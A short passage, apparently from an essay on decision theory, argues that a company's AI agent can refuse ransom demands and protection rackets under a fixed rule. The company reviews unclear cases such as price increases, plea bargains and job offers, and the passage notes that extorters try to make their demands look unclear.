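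A company can lose less by waiting if it settles the clear cases now. The robber's proposal is a threat under every plausible baseline, and better advisers are unlikely to discover that it was an offer. An agent can refuse ransom demands and protection rackets under a rule that its owner never expects to change, and the company can reserve its reviews for price increases, plea bargains and job offers. The company would still have to decide which cases are clear, and an extorter would try to make his demand look like an unclear one.
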